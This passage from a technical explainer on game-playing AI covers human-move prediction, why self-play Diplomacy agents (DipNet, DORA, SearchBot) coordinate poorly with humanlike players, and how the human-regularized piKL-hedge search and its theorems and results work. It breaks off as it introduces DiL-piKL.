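| Go, professionals, 2014–15 | 1.82% |
| Go, professionals, 2025 | 2.22% |

Evidence from search helps predict elite players' moves, even when added to a modern imitation model. The full version of Matilda, which trained on more data, raised top-1 accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% in blitz games by players rated 3000 and above. In chess, the engine's evaluations helped most in positions where Maia-3's top-ranked move had a tactical flaw and the human avoided it.

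Some of these players may have used an engine themselves. Known engine accounts and accounts that Lichess had flagged for violations made up 76% to 98% of the original data at 3000 and above. Carlson removed them, leaving 105 players, but some undetected cheating could remain. Cheating or engine study is unlikely to be the main reason search improved predictions, because search helped about as much with professional Go games from 2014–15, before strong Go engines were available.

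There is much less evidence about ordinary players. Matilda gained less than 1% over Maia-3 for players rated 2500 to 2800, but nearly all of the data in that range came from blitz games, for which it had no engine evaluations. It also had none for players rated below 2500. The small gains at these ratings are therefore weak evidence about whether search would help. The Go data do test this for amateurs, and search did not improve predictions of their moves.

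Matilda also does not show how well a fixed penalty would work with a modern network. Its additional network can learn when strong players are likely to notice a tactical flaw, while a planner with one λ gives the engine's evaluations the same weight in every position. A closer test would repeat Jacob and colleagues' 50-simulation search with Maia-3 on moves by players rated 1100 to 1999, the range in which search improved the original Maia networks' predictions.

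## Why do agents trained by self-play fail with human partners in Diplomacy?

Self-play produced superhuman programs in chess and Go, so researchers tried it in Diplomacy. The resulting agents did very well against copies of themselves but were often much weaker among humanlike players, mainly because they had learned ways of cooperating that those players did not share.

### What self-play guarantees

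In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Suppose Anna and Ben both follow an equilibrium. Ben cannot raise his score by changing his policy, so no change of his can lower Anna's. Her policy therefore earns at least its equilibrium score against any opponent, and in a balanced game she will not lose on average. Bakhtin and colleagues say this is why self-play could succeed in chess, Go and poker without human data. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) adds that the equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable, so it does not matter which one training finds.

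The argument fails when a third player, Carla, joins, because Ben may then make a change that hurts both himself and Anna while Carla gains what they lose. It also fails when Anna and Ben share a goal, since a mistake by Ben then hurts both of them.

A very small game shows what can go wrong. Two partners each choose left or right, and both score 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. "Always left" and "always right" are both equilibria. An agent trained by self-play will settle on one of them, depending on chance events early in training. From then on it scores 1 with its copies, so further training cannot improve it. If two teams each train an agent, the agents will have learned the same convention half the time, so their average score together is 0.5, the same as if they had chosen at random.

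Suppose that 95% of people choose right. An agent that settled on right scores 0.95 with them, and one that settled on left scores 0.05. The average over many training runs is again 0.5. A simple imitation policy, which chooses right 95% of the time, scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905.

According to Jacob and colleagues, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich showed in 2019 that self-play policies can do badly when they join a group of agents whose conventions they do not follow. To address this, Lerer and Peysakhovich added an imitation loss to the training, computed on samples of the group's behavior.

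Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, explain how the same situation arises in Diplomacy. A support order works only if it exactly matches the order it supports. Suppose France has an army in Paris, Germany has one in Munich, and both want to drive an Italian army out of Burgundy. Either France or Germany can attack with the other's support. But if both attack, both fail for lack of support, and if both give support, nobody attacks. Without messages, the two players need a shared expectation about who attacks and who supports.

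### DipNet's reinforcement learning

Paquette and colleagues further trained DipNet, their imitation policy for Diplomacy, through about a million steps of self-play. The reward combined the supply centers a player gained or lost during the game with the final result.

In their 2022 paper, Bakhtin and colleagues write that self-play training made DipNet stronger among self-play agents but weaker among imitators of humans. The published scores support the first claim better than the second. When Anthony and colleagues put one original DipNet among six copies of the self-play version, it scored only 8.3%, well below an equal share among seven players (14.3%). But one self-play agent among six original DipNets scored 15.1%, about an equal share. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports 18.9% for the same matchup. When the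 other six players used a different imitation policy, the self-play agent scored only 10.5%, but the original DipNet scored only 11.6% against the same opponents.

The agent's cooperation changed more clearly. Paquette and colleagues ran 1,000 games in which one agent controlled all seven powers, and counted how often units supported another player's units. They called this support effective if the attack or defense would have failed without it. The last column of the table is the product of the first two.

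| Players | Share of supports given to other players | Share of these that were effective | Effective supports for other players, as a share of all supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, full-press | 14.4% | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Humans, no-press | 14.7% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 0.5% |

After self-play, the agent supported other players more often, but its support was less effective. Ineffective supports can still be useful, since no-press players also use supports as signals. But conflicting conventions cannot explain the decline, because all seven players were copies of the same agent. Self-play seems to have made the agent worse at cooperating. Paquette and colleagues compare this with earlier work in which agents trained with simple reinforcement learning failed to learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's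 dilemma.

### Best response policy iteration

Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind also began with a policy that imitates humans but improved it differently. On each turn, their agent samples some candidate actions for itself and some likely actions for the other six players. It plays the candidate that its value function estimates would do best on average against the other players' sampled actions. After many such games, the researchers train a new policy to predict the chosen actions and a new value function to predict the results, then repeat the cycle. In the main experiments, half of the candidates always came from the original imitation policy, so human play kept influencing the agent's options.

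"Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration" compared three versions of its training method. *Iterated best response* (IBR) responds to the latest policy. The other two approximate *fictitious play*, in which each player responds to the average of the others' past play. FPPI-1 trains its network to imitate the average of all the best responses so far. FPPI-2 trains its network only on the newest best response, but computes that response against a mixture of all earlier policies.

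The table shows one agent's scores in games with six others. A win counts as 1 point, and the survivors of an unfinished game share the point equally.

| Single agent | Among six DipNet imitators | Among six DipNets after self-play | Among six FPPI-2 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet, imitation only | 14.2% | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| FPPI-1 | 26.4% | 28.0% | 4.5% |
| IBR | 20.7% | 30.5% | 10.9% |
| FPPI-2 | 19.4% | 32.5% | 12.7% |

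All three versions improved on imitation in every column of the paper's table. But FPPI-2 was the strongest of the three against agents trained by reinforcement learning and the weakest against imitators of humans, while FPPI-1 showed the opposite pattern. The paper's text describes FPPI-2 as the best single agent against every opponent, which the table contradicts. FPPI-1 may have retained more human habits because its network kept learning from early best responses, made when the policy was still close to its human starting point.

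During training, the agents improved quickly against DipNet and then leveled off, but they kept improving against a mixture of agents from the same family of methods. Much of what they learned later was therefore useful mainly against one another.

Agents from separate training runs of the same version played well together, with average scores between 12.7% and 14.4%, close to par. Every run started from a policy trained to imitate humans and kept drawing candidate moves from it, which probably helped the agents arrive at compatible conventions.

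### SearchBot

Gray and colleagues trained their agent, SearchBot, without self-play. It learned a policy and a value function from 46,148 human games and improved on them only by searching during play.

At each turn, SearchBot lists the most likely actions for every player under the imitation policy, usually five for each unit the player has. To evaluate a combination of actions, it simulates two or three movement turns in which everyone follows the imitation policy, and then applies the value function. It looks for an equilibrium among the listed actions by *regret matching*. An action's regret is the total amount by which it would have outscored the player's own policy in the rounds of calculation so far. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to those regrets. If three actions have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, their next probabilities are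 75%, 25% and 0%. All seven simulated players update this way for at least 256 rounds, and SearchBot then follows the policy computed for its own player.

In 116 anonymous games on the site webdiplomacy.net, SearchBot averaged a score of 26.6% and ranked 17th among 901 no-press players. Two leading human players also played 35 games against each of three programs, with six copies of the program in every game. They averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against SearchBot's imitation policy without search, and 5.7% against SearchBot.

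Seven copies of an agent that each compute their own equilibrium could choose incompatible ones. To check for this, Gray and colleagues averaged the policies from independent searches and found that the average was about as close to an equilibrium as the policy from a single search. The copies probably reach similar solutions because they consider the same humanlike actions and assume the same humanlike continuation.

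SearchBot shows that an agent can search for an equilibrium and still do well among people if human data determines which actions it considers and how it expects later turns to go. However, the search does not penalize unusual choices among those actions, and Jacob and colleagues found that this kind of search predicts human moves much less accurately than imitation does.

### DORA

DORA, which Bakhtin and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses no human games. It starts with random networks and plays against itself. On each turn, a policy network proposes actions for every player, and regret matching finds an approximate equilibrium among them. The researchers then train the policy network toward that equilibrium and the value network toward the expected score under it.

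Diplomacy has so many possible actions that the network may never propose some good ones, so DORA takes a promising action, changes the orders of a few neighboring units at random, and repeats this many times. If the best variation beats the player's current policy by a large enough margin, DORA adds it to the list of candidates.

The researchers first tested DORA on a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, with the same map and rules, and found that self-play was enough to beat top human players. Five of the variant's top players, including the one ranked first, played 26 games against it after practicing as much as they wanted. DORA won 87% of the games, or 78% after a correction for luck. However, it was not a perfect equilibrium player, since an opponent trained specifically to exploit it won 90.5% of the time.

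The seven-player game went differently. Six DORAs easily beat any outsider, and a single SearchBot among them scored 1.1%. But a single DORA among six SearchBots scored only 11.0%, less than an equal share of about 14.3%. Among six DipNets, which are much weaker, it scored 22.8%, about the same as a new imitation policy with a similar network (23.4%).

Lack of training may explain part of this. Seven-player games take more compute to simulate, and the researchers used a smaller network for them. In a related experiment, brief extra training with the search for new actions raised the score of an agent trained from scratch from 3.5% to 8.0% when it played among SearchBots.

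But the researchers also trained a second DORA from a different random start. One run scored 7.5% against six copies of the other, which scored 3.2% when the roles were reversed. If one run had been stronger, it should have scored above an equal share of one seventh, or about 14.3%, when playing alone against copies of the other, but both scored well below that. The same thing happens in the two-convention game when one agent has learned left and the other right. This compares only two runs, but it suggests that DORA does badly among humanlike agents largely because their conventions are unfamiliar to it.

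In later games with people, DORA averaged slightly below par. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) published comments from three Diplomacy experts who reviewed some of these games without knowing which agent they were judging. One expert thought DORA tried to cooperate but misjudged what humans were likely to do, and did not allow for players who would rather take revenge than make their best move. Another wrote that it attacked too many players at once, without considering that they would turn against it.

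### Why a human starting point is not enough

An obvious remedy is to start self-play from a policy trained on human games. This would work in the two-convention game. If both players start by choosing right 95% of the time, each does better by choosing right, so self-play would strengthen the human convention.

Diplomacy involves far more choices, and they depend on one another. When self-play starts from a policy that imitates humans, the first update adapts the policy to human play. Each later update adapts it to copies of itself that have already changed. If all seven copies drop a human habit together, none of them necessarily loses by it, so rewarding wins does not restore the habit.

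Bakhtin and colleagues tested this with HumanDNVI, which trains much like DORA but starts from human imitation and does not search for new actions. In a second version, HumanDNVI-NPU ("no proposal update"), the original imitation policy proposes all the actions during training games, and a newly trained policy proposes them only when the finished agent plays. The table shows one agent's scores in games with six others at different points in training.

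| Agent | Training updates | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanDNVI | 100,000 | 30.6% | 20.5% |
| HumanDNVI | 300,000 | 25.3% | 18.6% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 50,000 | 45.6% | 36.3% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 100,000 | 41.4% | 34.3% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 300,000 | 35.9% | 28.4% |

Starting from human data helped a great deal, since all of these scores are better than DORA's. But both versions did worse among humanlike agents as training went on. The scores fell throughout, though some of the individual drops are within the margin of error. Freezing the proposals and stopping early gave the best results. Even so, one copy of the best version scored only 3.2% against six DORAs, and one DORA scored 2.2% against six copies of that version.

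The agents' moves also became less human. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) retrained DNVI from a human starting point and found that it predicted human moves less accurately as training went on. Jacob and colleagues measured a top-1 accuracy of 29.1% for DORA and 37.8% for HumanDNVI-NPU. Imitation policies of the period predicted roughly 60% of unit orders, although on different test sets.

HumanDNVI-NPU predicted human moves poorly even though only the human policy proposed actions in its training games. Limiting an agent to options that humans consider therefore does not make it choose among them as humans do. HumanDNVI-NPU still scored well among SearchBots, so an agent can predict human moves poorly and do well against humanlike opponents, at least when those opponents are programs.

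### Coordination without human data

Some researchers have tried to change self-play so that agents do not learn arbitrary conventions. If this worked well enough, an agent could cooperate with people without training on any human games.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues proposed *other-play* in 2020, which randomly relabels interchangeable parts of the game, such as left and right, for one partner during training. An agent then gains nothing by settling on "left", because its partner's left may be its own right. Suppose the two-convention game has a third option, "middle", which scores 0.9 if both partners choose it. Two ordinary self-play agents that have each settled on left or right still average 0.5 together. Two agents trained with other-play both choose middle and score 0.9. But an agent that chooses middle scores close to zero with people who nearly always choose right.

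Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced *off-belief learning* in 2021 to stop agents from inventing private codes. The agent interprets its partner's past actions as if they came from a fixed, simple policy, such as one that acts at random. An action then conveys only what it would reveal under that policy.

In *fictitious co-play*, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues also presented in 2021, an agent trains with a pool of separately trained self-play agents and earlier, less skilled versions of them. The agent can learn to adapt to its partner. If the two-convention game lasts ten rounds and the partner always makes the same choice, the agent can guess in the first round and copy its partner afterwards, for an average of 0.95 per round. Adapting is harder in Diplomacy, where there are many more conventions to identify and a failed attack in the first year can lose a player the game.

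None of these methods can determine in advance which of two equally good conventions people use, so an agent playing a single round of the two-convention game has to get that information from people.

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues judged that such methods had achieved some success in simplified settings, but that nobody had shown them to be competitive with humans in large cooperative environments. Much of the research on coordination without human data uses Hanabi, a smaller game. The launch of the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge in 2025 suggests that researchers do not consider the problem solved even in Hanabi.

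## How does piKL compute a strong policy that stays near human play?

piKL takes its information about human conventions from an imitation policy and applies it every time the agent chooses a move. The formula for a single decision is not enough in Diplomacy, where the rewards depend on what six other players do on the same turn. Jacob and colleagues therefore built the penalty into hedge, an algorithm from the 1990s that finds equilibria through repeated calculation. They call the combination piKL-hedge, and the Diplomacy agent that uses it piKL-HedgeBot.

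### Regret and hedge

A player's *regret* is how much more they would have scored by making the best single choice in every round. Suppose Anna and Ben play ten rounds of the two-convention game, in which both score 1 if they choose the same side. Ben chooses right seven times and left three times. If Anna picks a side at random each time, she can expect to score 5. She would have scored 7 by always choosing right, so her expected regret is 2, or 0.2 per round. A *no-regret* algorithm's regret per round shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other players do.

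Hedge is a no-regret algorithm. In each round it sets a player's policy to

π(a) ∝ exp( Q(a) / κ )

Q(a) is the average reward action a would have earned in the rounds so far, given what the other players chose. The temperature κ (kappa) controls how sharply the policy favors the best action. It starts high, when Q averages only a few rounds, and shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

SearchBot's method, regret matching, turns regrets of 3, 1 and −2 into probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. Hedge, with a learning rate of 1, turns them into 88%, 12% and 0.6%. It favors the leading action more strongly but never gives the others zero probability.

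The agent simulates the rounds before it makes its real move, and every simulated player runs hedge. The players' policies may never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who leans toward rock makes paper attractive to the opponent, which makes scissors attractive to the first player, and so on. Hedge therefore returns each player's average policy over all the rounds.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average policies approach an equilibrium. If each player's regret per round is at most 0.01, neither could have earned more than 0.01 extra per round by making the same choice every time. Their rewards sum to zero, so neither can gain more than 0.02 by switching away from its average policy while the other player keeps to theirs.

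In games with more than two players or with shared goals, hedge guarantees only a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play from which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action. Suppose Anna and Ben want to match, and they both choose left in half of the rounds and right in the other half. They match every time, so neither has any regret. But each player's average policy is 50% left and 50% right, and if they follow those policies independently, they match only half the time. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) note that hedge often comes close to an ordinary equilibrium in practice.

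### piKL-hedge step by step

In Diplomacy, piKL-HedgeBot chooses its orders for a turn as follows:

1. It samples up to 30 candidate actions for each player from the imitation policy, with at most 3.5 candidates per unit. It leaves out the least likely actions, which together make up 5% of the probability.
2. Each simulated player draws one action from their current policy.
3. For each candidate action of each player, the value network estimates that player's result if they had chosen it while the other six kept the actions they drew. These estimates update the averages Q(a).
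4. Each player's policy becomes π(a) ∝ exp[ (Q(a) + λ · log τ(a)) / (κ + λ) ].
5. The agent repeats steps 2 to 4 for 512 rounds, averages its own policies over the rounds, and draws its real action from the average.

Seven players with 30 candidate actions each have about 22 billion possible combinations of actions. Because step 2 uses sampling, the value network needs to evaluate only about 200 combinations per round, or roughly 100,000 in all.

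The formula in step 4 gives the policy that maximizes average reward, minus λ times the KL divergence from the anchor, plus κ times the policy's *entropy*, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability. If λ is zero, the formula reduces to hedge. If κ is zero, it becomes the single-decision formula, π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

The earlier three-action example shows the effect of κ. The human probabilities were 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the rewards were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and λ was 0.1. At κ = 0.1 the policy is (0.31, 0.31, 0.38), and at κ = 0.01 it is (0.30, 0.29, 0.41). As κ approaches zero, the policy approaches the single-decision answer of (0.29, 0.29, 0.42).

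Jacob and colleagues use a rule of thumb that sets κ after t rounds to 0.3 times the standard deviation of the player's rewards so far, divided by √t. If the standard deviation is 0.05, κ falls from 0.015 after the first round to about 0.0007 after 512 rounds. This is far below a λ of 0.1, so with that λ the anchor soon dominates. But it is still several times larger than a λ of 0.0001, so an agent with that λ will behave much like plain hedge.

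The value network also reflects human play, because it estimates how a position will turn out if everyone keeps playing roughly as the imitation policy does. SearchBot got better estimates from short simulations than from evaluating a position directly, so Jacob and colleagues trained a new value network to predict the results of such simulations. They took positions from human games, played each one forward for four to eight phases with the imitation policy, and used the old network's estimate of the final position as the target. piKL-HedgeBot can therefore evaluate the position right after the current turn without simulating further.

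### What the theorems guarantee

Jacob and colleagues' first theorem limits how far a player's average policy π̄ can move from the anchor after T rounds:

KL(π̄‖τ) ≤ (R/T + D) / λ

R is the player's total regret, with the KL penalty counted as part of the reward, and D is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. As the regret per round shrinks, the limit approaches D/λ. The theorem applies to any number of players, whatever the others do.

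This limit follows from comparing piKL-hedge with a player who follows the anchor in every round. That player pays no penalty and earns at most D less reward per round. If piKL-hedge's average penalty were larger than D + R/T, following the anchor would have beaten it by more than its regret, which is impossible. The KL divergence of an average policy is never larger than the average of the divergences, so the limit also applies to π̄. The published proof wrongly drops a negative term from the larger side of an inequality, but this comparison gives the same bound.

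The paper describes the divergence as converging to D/λ, but the argument shows only that it ends up no larger than that, and it can be much smaller. In the three-action example at λ = 0.1, the rewards span 0.3, so the theorem allows up to 3 nats, while the actual divergence is 0.68 nats. Even a policy that always chose the rarest action would reach only 3.00 nats, so the bound rules out no policy in this case.

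The second theorem concerns strength and applies only to two-player zero-sum games. It states that the average policies approach an approximate equilibrium of the original game, without the penalty. The most that either player could gain by changing policy is the larger of the two players' values of

λ · max log(1/τ(a))

where the maximum is over the player's actions. The reason is that changing policy can never raise a player's penalty by more than this amount. A change that gained more reward would therefore still be worthwhile after the penalty, and the players would not yet be in equilibrium in the penalized game.

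If the rarest candidate has a human probability of one in a thousand, log(1/τ) is about 6.9. At λ = 0.001, neither player could gain more than 0.007 by deviating. At λ = 0.1, the limit is 0.69, which is a weak guarantee if a loss counts as 0 and a win as 1. Both limits cover only actions on the candidate list, so an opponent might gain more with a strong move outside it.

Bakhtin and colleagues later proved that in two-player zero-sum games, the players' current policies converge as well as their average policies. When λ is positive, the penalized game has a single equilibrium, and the current policies converge to it. Bakhtin and colleagues also removed a condition on the learning rate from the earlier regret bound.

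No theorem guarantees that piKL-hedge will play seven-player Diplomacy well, so the evidence for the agent's strength comes from the games it played. Jacob and colleagues' proofs also assume a fixed learning rate, while their experiments use one that shrinks over time.

### A uniform anchor

The anchor can also be a policy that doesn't come from human data. With a uniform anchor, which gives every action the same probability, piKL-hedge approaches a *quantal response equilibrium* in two-player zero-sum games. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced this concept in 1995 to model people who make mistakes. Each player chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected reward when everyone else plays this way too, so larger mistakes are less likely than smaller ones.

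Jacob and colleagues demonstrated this in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide their coins among several fields and the one with more coins on a field wins it. With 10 coins and three fields, each player can divide the coins in 66 ways. As λ rose, the policy moved closer to choosing each with equal probability and became easier to exploit.

With a uniform anchor, an absurd action and a popular one have the same probability unless their rewards differ. In the three-action example at λ = 0.1, a uniform anchor gives a policy of (0.04, 0.11, 0.84), compared with (0.29, 0.29, 0.42) for the human anchor. Jacob and colleagues describe their method as a generalization of quantal response that adds knowledge of which actions people are likely to choose.

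### Two conventions with a human anchor

The two-convention game shows how a human anchor helps players coordinate and where it can fail. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose 80% of people choose right and 20% choose left, and two piKL players with the same λ use this distribution as their anchor.

If the partner chooses right with probability p, choosing right earns p on average and choosing left earns 1 − p. The single-decision formula then makes the odds of right to left 4 · exp((2p − 1)/λ), where the 4 comes from the human odds of 80 to 20. In equilibrium both players choose right with the same probability, so these odds must equal p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms gives

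log( p / (1 − p) ) = log 4 + (2p − 1)/λ

The table lists the stable solutions, which the players return to after a small disturbance. The last column gives the average score with a person who chooses right 80% of the time.

| λ | Probability of choosing right | Score with people |
|---|---|---|
| No departure from the anchor | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 0.1, first solution | 0.99999 | 0.80 |
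| 0.1, second solution | 0.0002 | 0.20 |

At λ = 1 there is only one solution, in which the players choose right even more often than people do, because each expects the other to favor right too. At λ = 0.1, the players may instead settle on left, the convention that people rarely use. This second solution exists only when λ is below about 0.225. At λ = 0.1 the players match almost every time in either solution, so games between copies of the agent would not show that the left solution works badly with people.

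The human anchor still makes right the more likely outcome. At λ = 0.1, the dividing line between the two solutions is p = 0.41. Players who start from the anchor, or even from a 50-50 split, are above this line and tend to move toward right.

The players can still end up choosing left by chance, because piKL-hedge samples actions. If both draw their first actions from the anchor, there is a 4% chance that both draw left. Left then has an average reward of 1 and right an average of 0, so both players will almost certainly choose left in the next round unless κ is still large.

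piKL allows each player to have a different λ, which offers a way out. If the agent uses λ = 0.1 but models its partner with λ = 1, the simulated partner chooses right at least 59% of the time, whatever the agent does. The agent's best choice is then always right, and the second solution disappears.

### Results in Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues compared piKL-HedgeBot with two agents that have no human penalty: HedgeBot, which uses plain hedge, and RMBot, which uses regret matching. All three use the same networks and choose from candidates sampled the same way from the same imitation policy, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty.

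The researchers measured human likeness by how often each agent predicted individual unit orders in 226 human games that the networks had not trained on. They measured strength by running about 700 games per setting with one agent against six copies of the imitation policy. They also reversed the roles, with one imitation policy against six copies of the agent. With seven players, an equal share is 14.3%.

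| Agent | Agent's score among six imitators | Imitator's score among six copies of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| piKL-HedgeBot, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% | 8.3% |
| piKL-HedgeBot, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% | 2.5% |
| piKL-HedgeBot, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% | 1.8% |
| piKL-HedgeBot, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% | 2.1% |
| piKL-HedgeBot, λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% | 1.6% |
| HedgeBot | 46.5% | 1.5% |
| RMBot | 46.2% | 1.4% |

At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy for players of all ratings, and it matched the policy's cross-entropy. The paper reports that the agent scored 1.4 times as high as the imitation policy, although its score of 21.1% is closer to 1.5 times an equal share.

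At λ = 0.001, the agent was both stronger and more humanlike than the agents without a penalty. According to the paper, its score rose by about 5% and its accuracy by about 6%. The table shows a slightly larger score gain of 6.2 percentage points over HedgeBot. Each of the two scores has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, though λ = 0.001 was the best of five settings. The accuracy axis of the plot in Jacob and colleagues' conference slides runs from 40% to 52.5%, so a gain of 6 points seems to close roughly half of the gap between unregularized search and imitation.

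In chess and Go, search had predicted human moves better than imitation alone. In Diplomacy, search with the human-regularization penalty predicted them better than search without it, but at best it matched the accuracy of the imitation policy, and no value of λ gave a clear improvement over that policy.

These games also favored piKL-HedgeBot because its opponents were copies of its anchor, the imitation policy. The penalty therefore pulled its model of the other players toward the policy they were using. Human players differ from the imitation policy and from one another.

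A second experiment used more varied opponents, with all seven seats filled at random from a pool of eight agents. The pool held two versions of DipNet, SearchBot, SearchBot's imitation policy, an agent that plays an approximate best response, the new imitation policy, RMBot and one version of piKL-HedgeBot. With λ = 0.001, piKL-HedgeBot averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for RMBot and 7.9% for the new imitation policy.

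The advantage over imitation is very large, but the advantage over RMBot is not conclusive, since each score has a standard error of 0.7 points. The researchers repeated the experiment with the other values of λ, changing only the version of piKL-HedgeBot in the pool:

| λ | piKL-HedgeBot | RMBot in the same pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.6% | 36.8% |
| 0.01 | 29.9% | 31.7% |
| 0.001 | 32.9% | 31.3% |
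| 0.0001 | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| 0.00001 | 31.9% | 32.2% |

piKL-HedgeBot did better than RMBot only at λ = 0.001. The experiments support the claim that a mild penalty makes search more humanlike without weakening it. The evidence that it also makes search stronger comes mostly from the games against copies of the anchor.

piKL-HedgeBot also did slightly better than SearchBot, with a score of 16.6% when it played alone among six SearchBots. This rose to 20.3% when it used SearchBot's more expensive search settings. Its networks were newer than SearchBot's, however, so the penalty may not deserve all the credit.

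### Results in Hanabi

Jacob and colleagues used the card game Hanabi to test whether the penalty helps when partners share a goal. Two to five players try to play cards in the right order, and each sees everyone's cards except their own. The maximum score is 25. For two-player games, they added the human penalty to SPARTA, a search method that assumes the partner follows a known policy. They used an imitation policy trained on about 236,000 human games.

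SPARTA's assumption is correct if only one player searches. If both search, each departs from the policy the other expects. The table shows the average scores when every player, including the imitation policy, always chose its most probable action.

| Agent | One player searches | Both players search |
|---|---|---|
| Search without a penalty | 22.8 | 20.0 |
| Search with λ = 0.5 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| Search with λ = 2 | 22.4 | 22.9 |

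The imitation policy scored 19.7 without search. Having a second player search too undid most of the gain from the first player's search when there was no penalty, but improved the score when there was one. This is probably because both players then stayed close enough to the imitation policy that their assumptions about each other remained roughly correct.

Search without a penalty predicted only 25.3% of human moves, while the imitation policy predicted 63.6%. At λ = 2, piKL predicted 62.4%, so it achieved most of the improvement in score with little loss of human likeness. However, the scores come from games between copies of the agent and do not measure how well it would play with a person.

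### What does a human anchor add?

Many game-playing algorithms use the same kind of penalty without any human data. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied one called *magnetic mirror descent*. In each step it chooses the policy that maximizes

Σₐ π(a) · Q(a) − α · KL(π‖ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π‖πₜ)

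The reference policy ρ, called the magnet, corresponds to piKL's anchor, and α corresponds to λ. The last term keeps each new policy close to the current one, πₜ, so that the players don't overreact to each other. When the policies stop changing, they satisfy π(a) ∝ ρ(a) · exp(Q(a)/α), which is piKL's formula in different notation.

With a uniform magnet, the method converges exponentially fast to a quantal response equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The researchers checked this on several games, including single turns of a two-player version of Diplomacy with up to 50 actions per player. The mathematical guarantee also covers other magnets, including a human policy.

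The penalty steadies learning in these algorithms. Without it, two players who keep adapting to each other can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. But the penalty also shifts the equilibrium toward the reference policy, which is undesirable if the goal is to play as well as possible. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes two remedies. The designer can gradually weaken the penalty or let the reference policy slowly follow the agent's own policy. Either way, the algorithm eventually reaches an equilibrium of the original game.

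In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) compared a uniform reference with one based on a running average of the agent's own network weights, in games with many useless actions. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, players had to steer across a grid to the square for their throw, and they forfeited if they did not reach a square in time. With a uniform reference and a steadily weakening penalty, the agent learned almost nothing for about 7 million steps, because the penalty kept pulling it toward movements that led to a forfeit. With the running-average reference, the agent had converged by 2 million steps.

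This problem would be much worse in Diplomacy, where most of the possible actions are pointless. A human anchor avoids it because people rarely give pointless orders. In Jacob and colleagues' experiments, however, the candidate list already avoided it for every agent, including HedgeBot. The differences between HedgeBot and piKL-HedgeBot therefore come from how the penalty changes the choice among plausible actions. The researchers report no Diplomacy games with a fixed uniform anchor, which would have shown how much of that effect depends on the anchor being human.

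Agents can become very strong without a human reference. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presented Ataraxos, which learned the board game Stratego from self-play alone. It uses a strong penalty early in training and a weaker one later, and it searches during play. Training cost a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The same techniques set new records in Hanabi for every number of players.

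Stratego is a two-player zero-sum game, so Ataraxos does not need information about its opponent's conventions. Its Hanabi records show that a team can coordinate extremely well without human data, but the paper describes no Hanabi games with human partners.

In the two-convention game with a uniform anchor and λ = 1, the only equilibrium is to choose at random, which scores 0.5 with people. At λ = 0.1, there is one stable equilibrium near "always right" and another near "always left", and nothing in the game or the anchor favors either. An anchor that follows the agent's own policy would reinforce whichever side the agent happened to prefer first. The 80/20 anchor provides the missing information about which side to favor, and moves the agent toward right.

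The pull toward human conventions would disappear if the penalty faded away or the human anchor moved with the agent. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) analyzes games with a fixed reference policy for each player, and notes that a fixed reference serves to prevent drift when behavior must stay close to a trusted policy. Stratego programs try to remove the shift toward the reference by the end of training, but in piKL that shift is the purpose of the penalty.

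## How did a human-regularized agent come first in a no-press Diplomacy tournament?

piKL-HedgeBot searched with a penalty for leaving human play, but its networks came from human games alone and it used one λ for all seven players. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues changed both. Their search assumes a mixture of players, some closer to the human anchor than others, and they ran this search inside self-play to train better networks. The resulting agent, Diplodocus, came first in a tournament with 62 people.

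### Players of different types

The new search algorithm, *DiL-piKL* (distributional lambda piKL), gives each simulated player a list of possible λ values, or *types*, instead of a single value. In every round of the calculation, each player draws a λ from the list and applies piKL's update rule with it. A player who draws 0.1 stays fairly close to human play in that round, while one who draws 0.0001 pursues reward almost exclusively.

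Bakhtin and colleagues interpret the list in two ways. It can describe a population of people who differ in how well they pursue reward and don't know one another's types. It can also describe human error more accurately than a single λ. With a single λ, the probability of a move falls exponentially with the reward it gives up, so a λ small enough to make minor mistakes rare makes serious ones practically impossible, although people do make them.

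The next table illustrates this with two moves that have equal probability under the human anchor. It shows how often a player chooses the worse move, depending on how much lower that move's expected score is.

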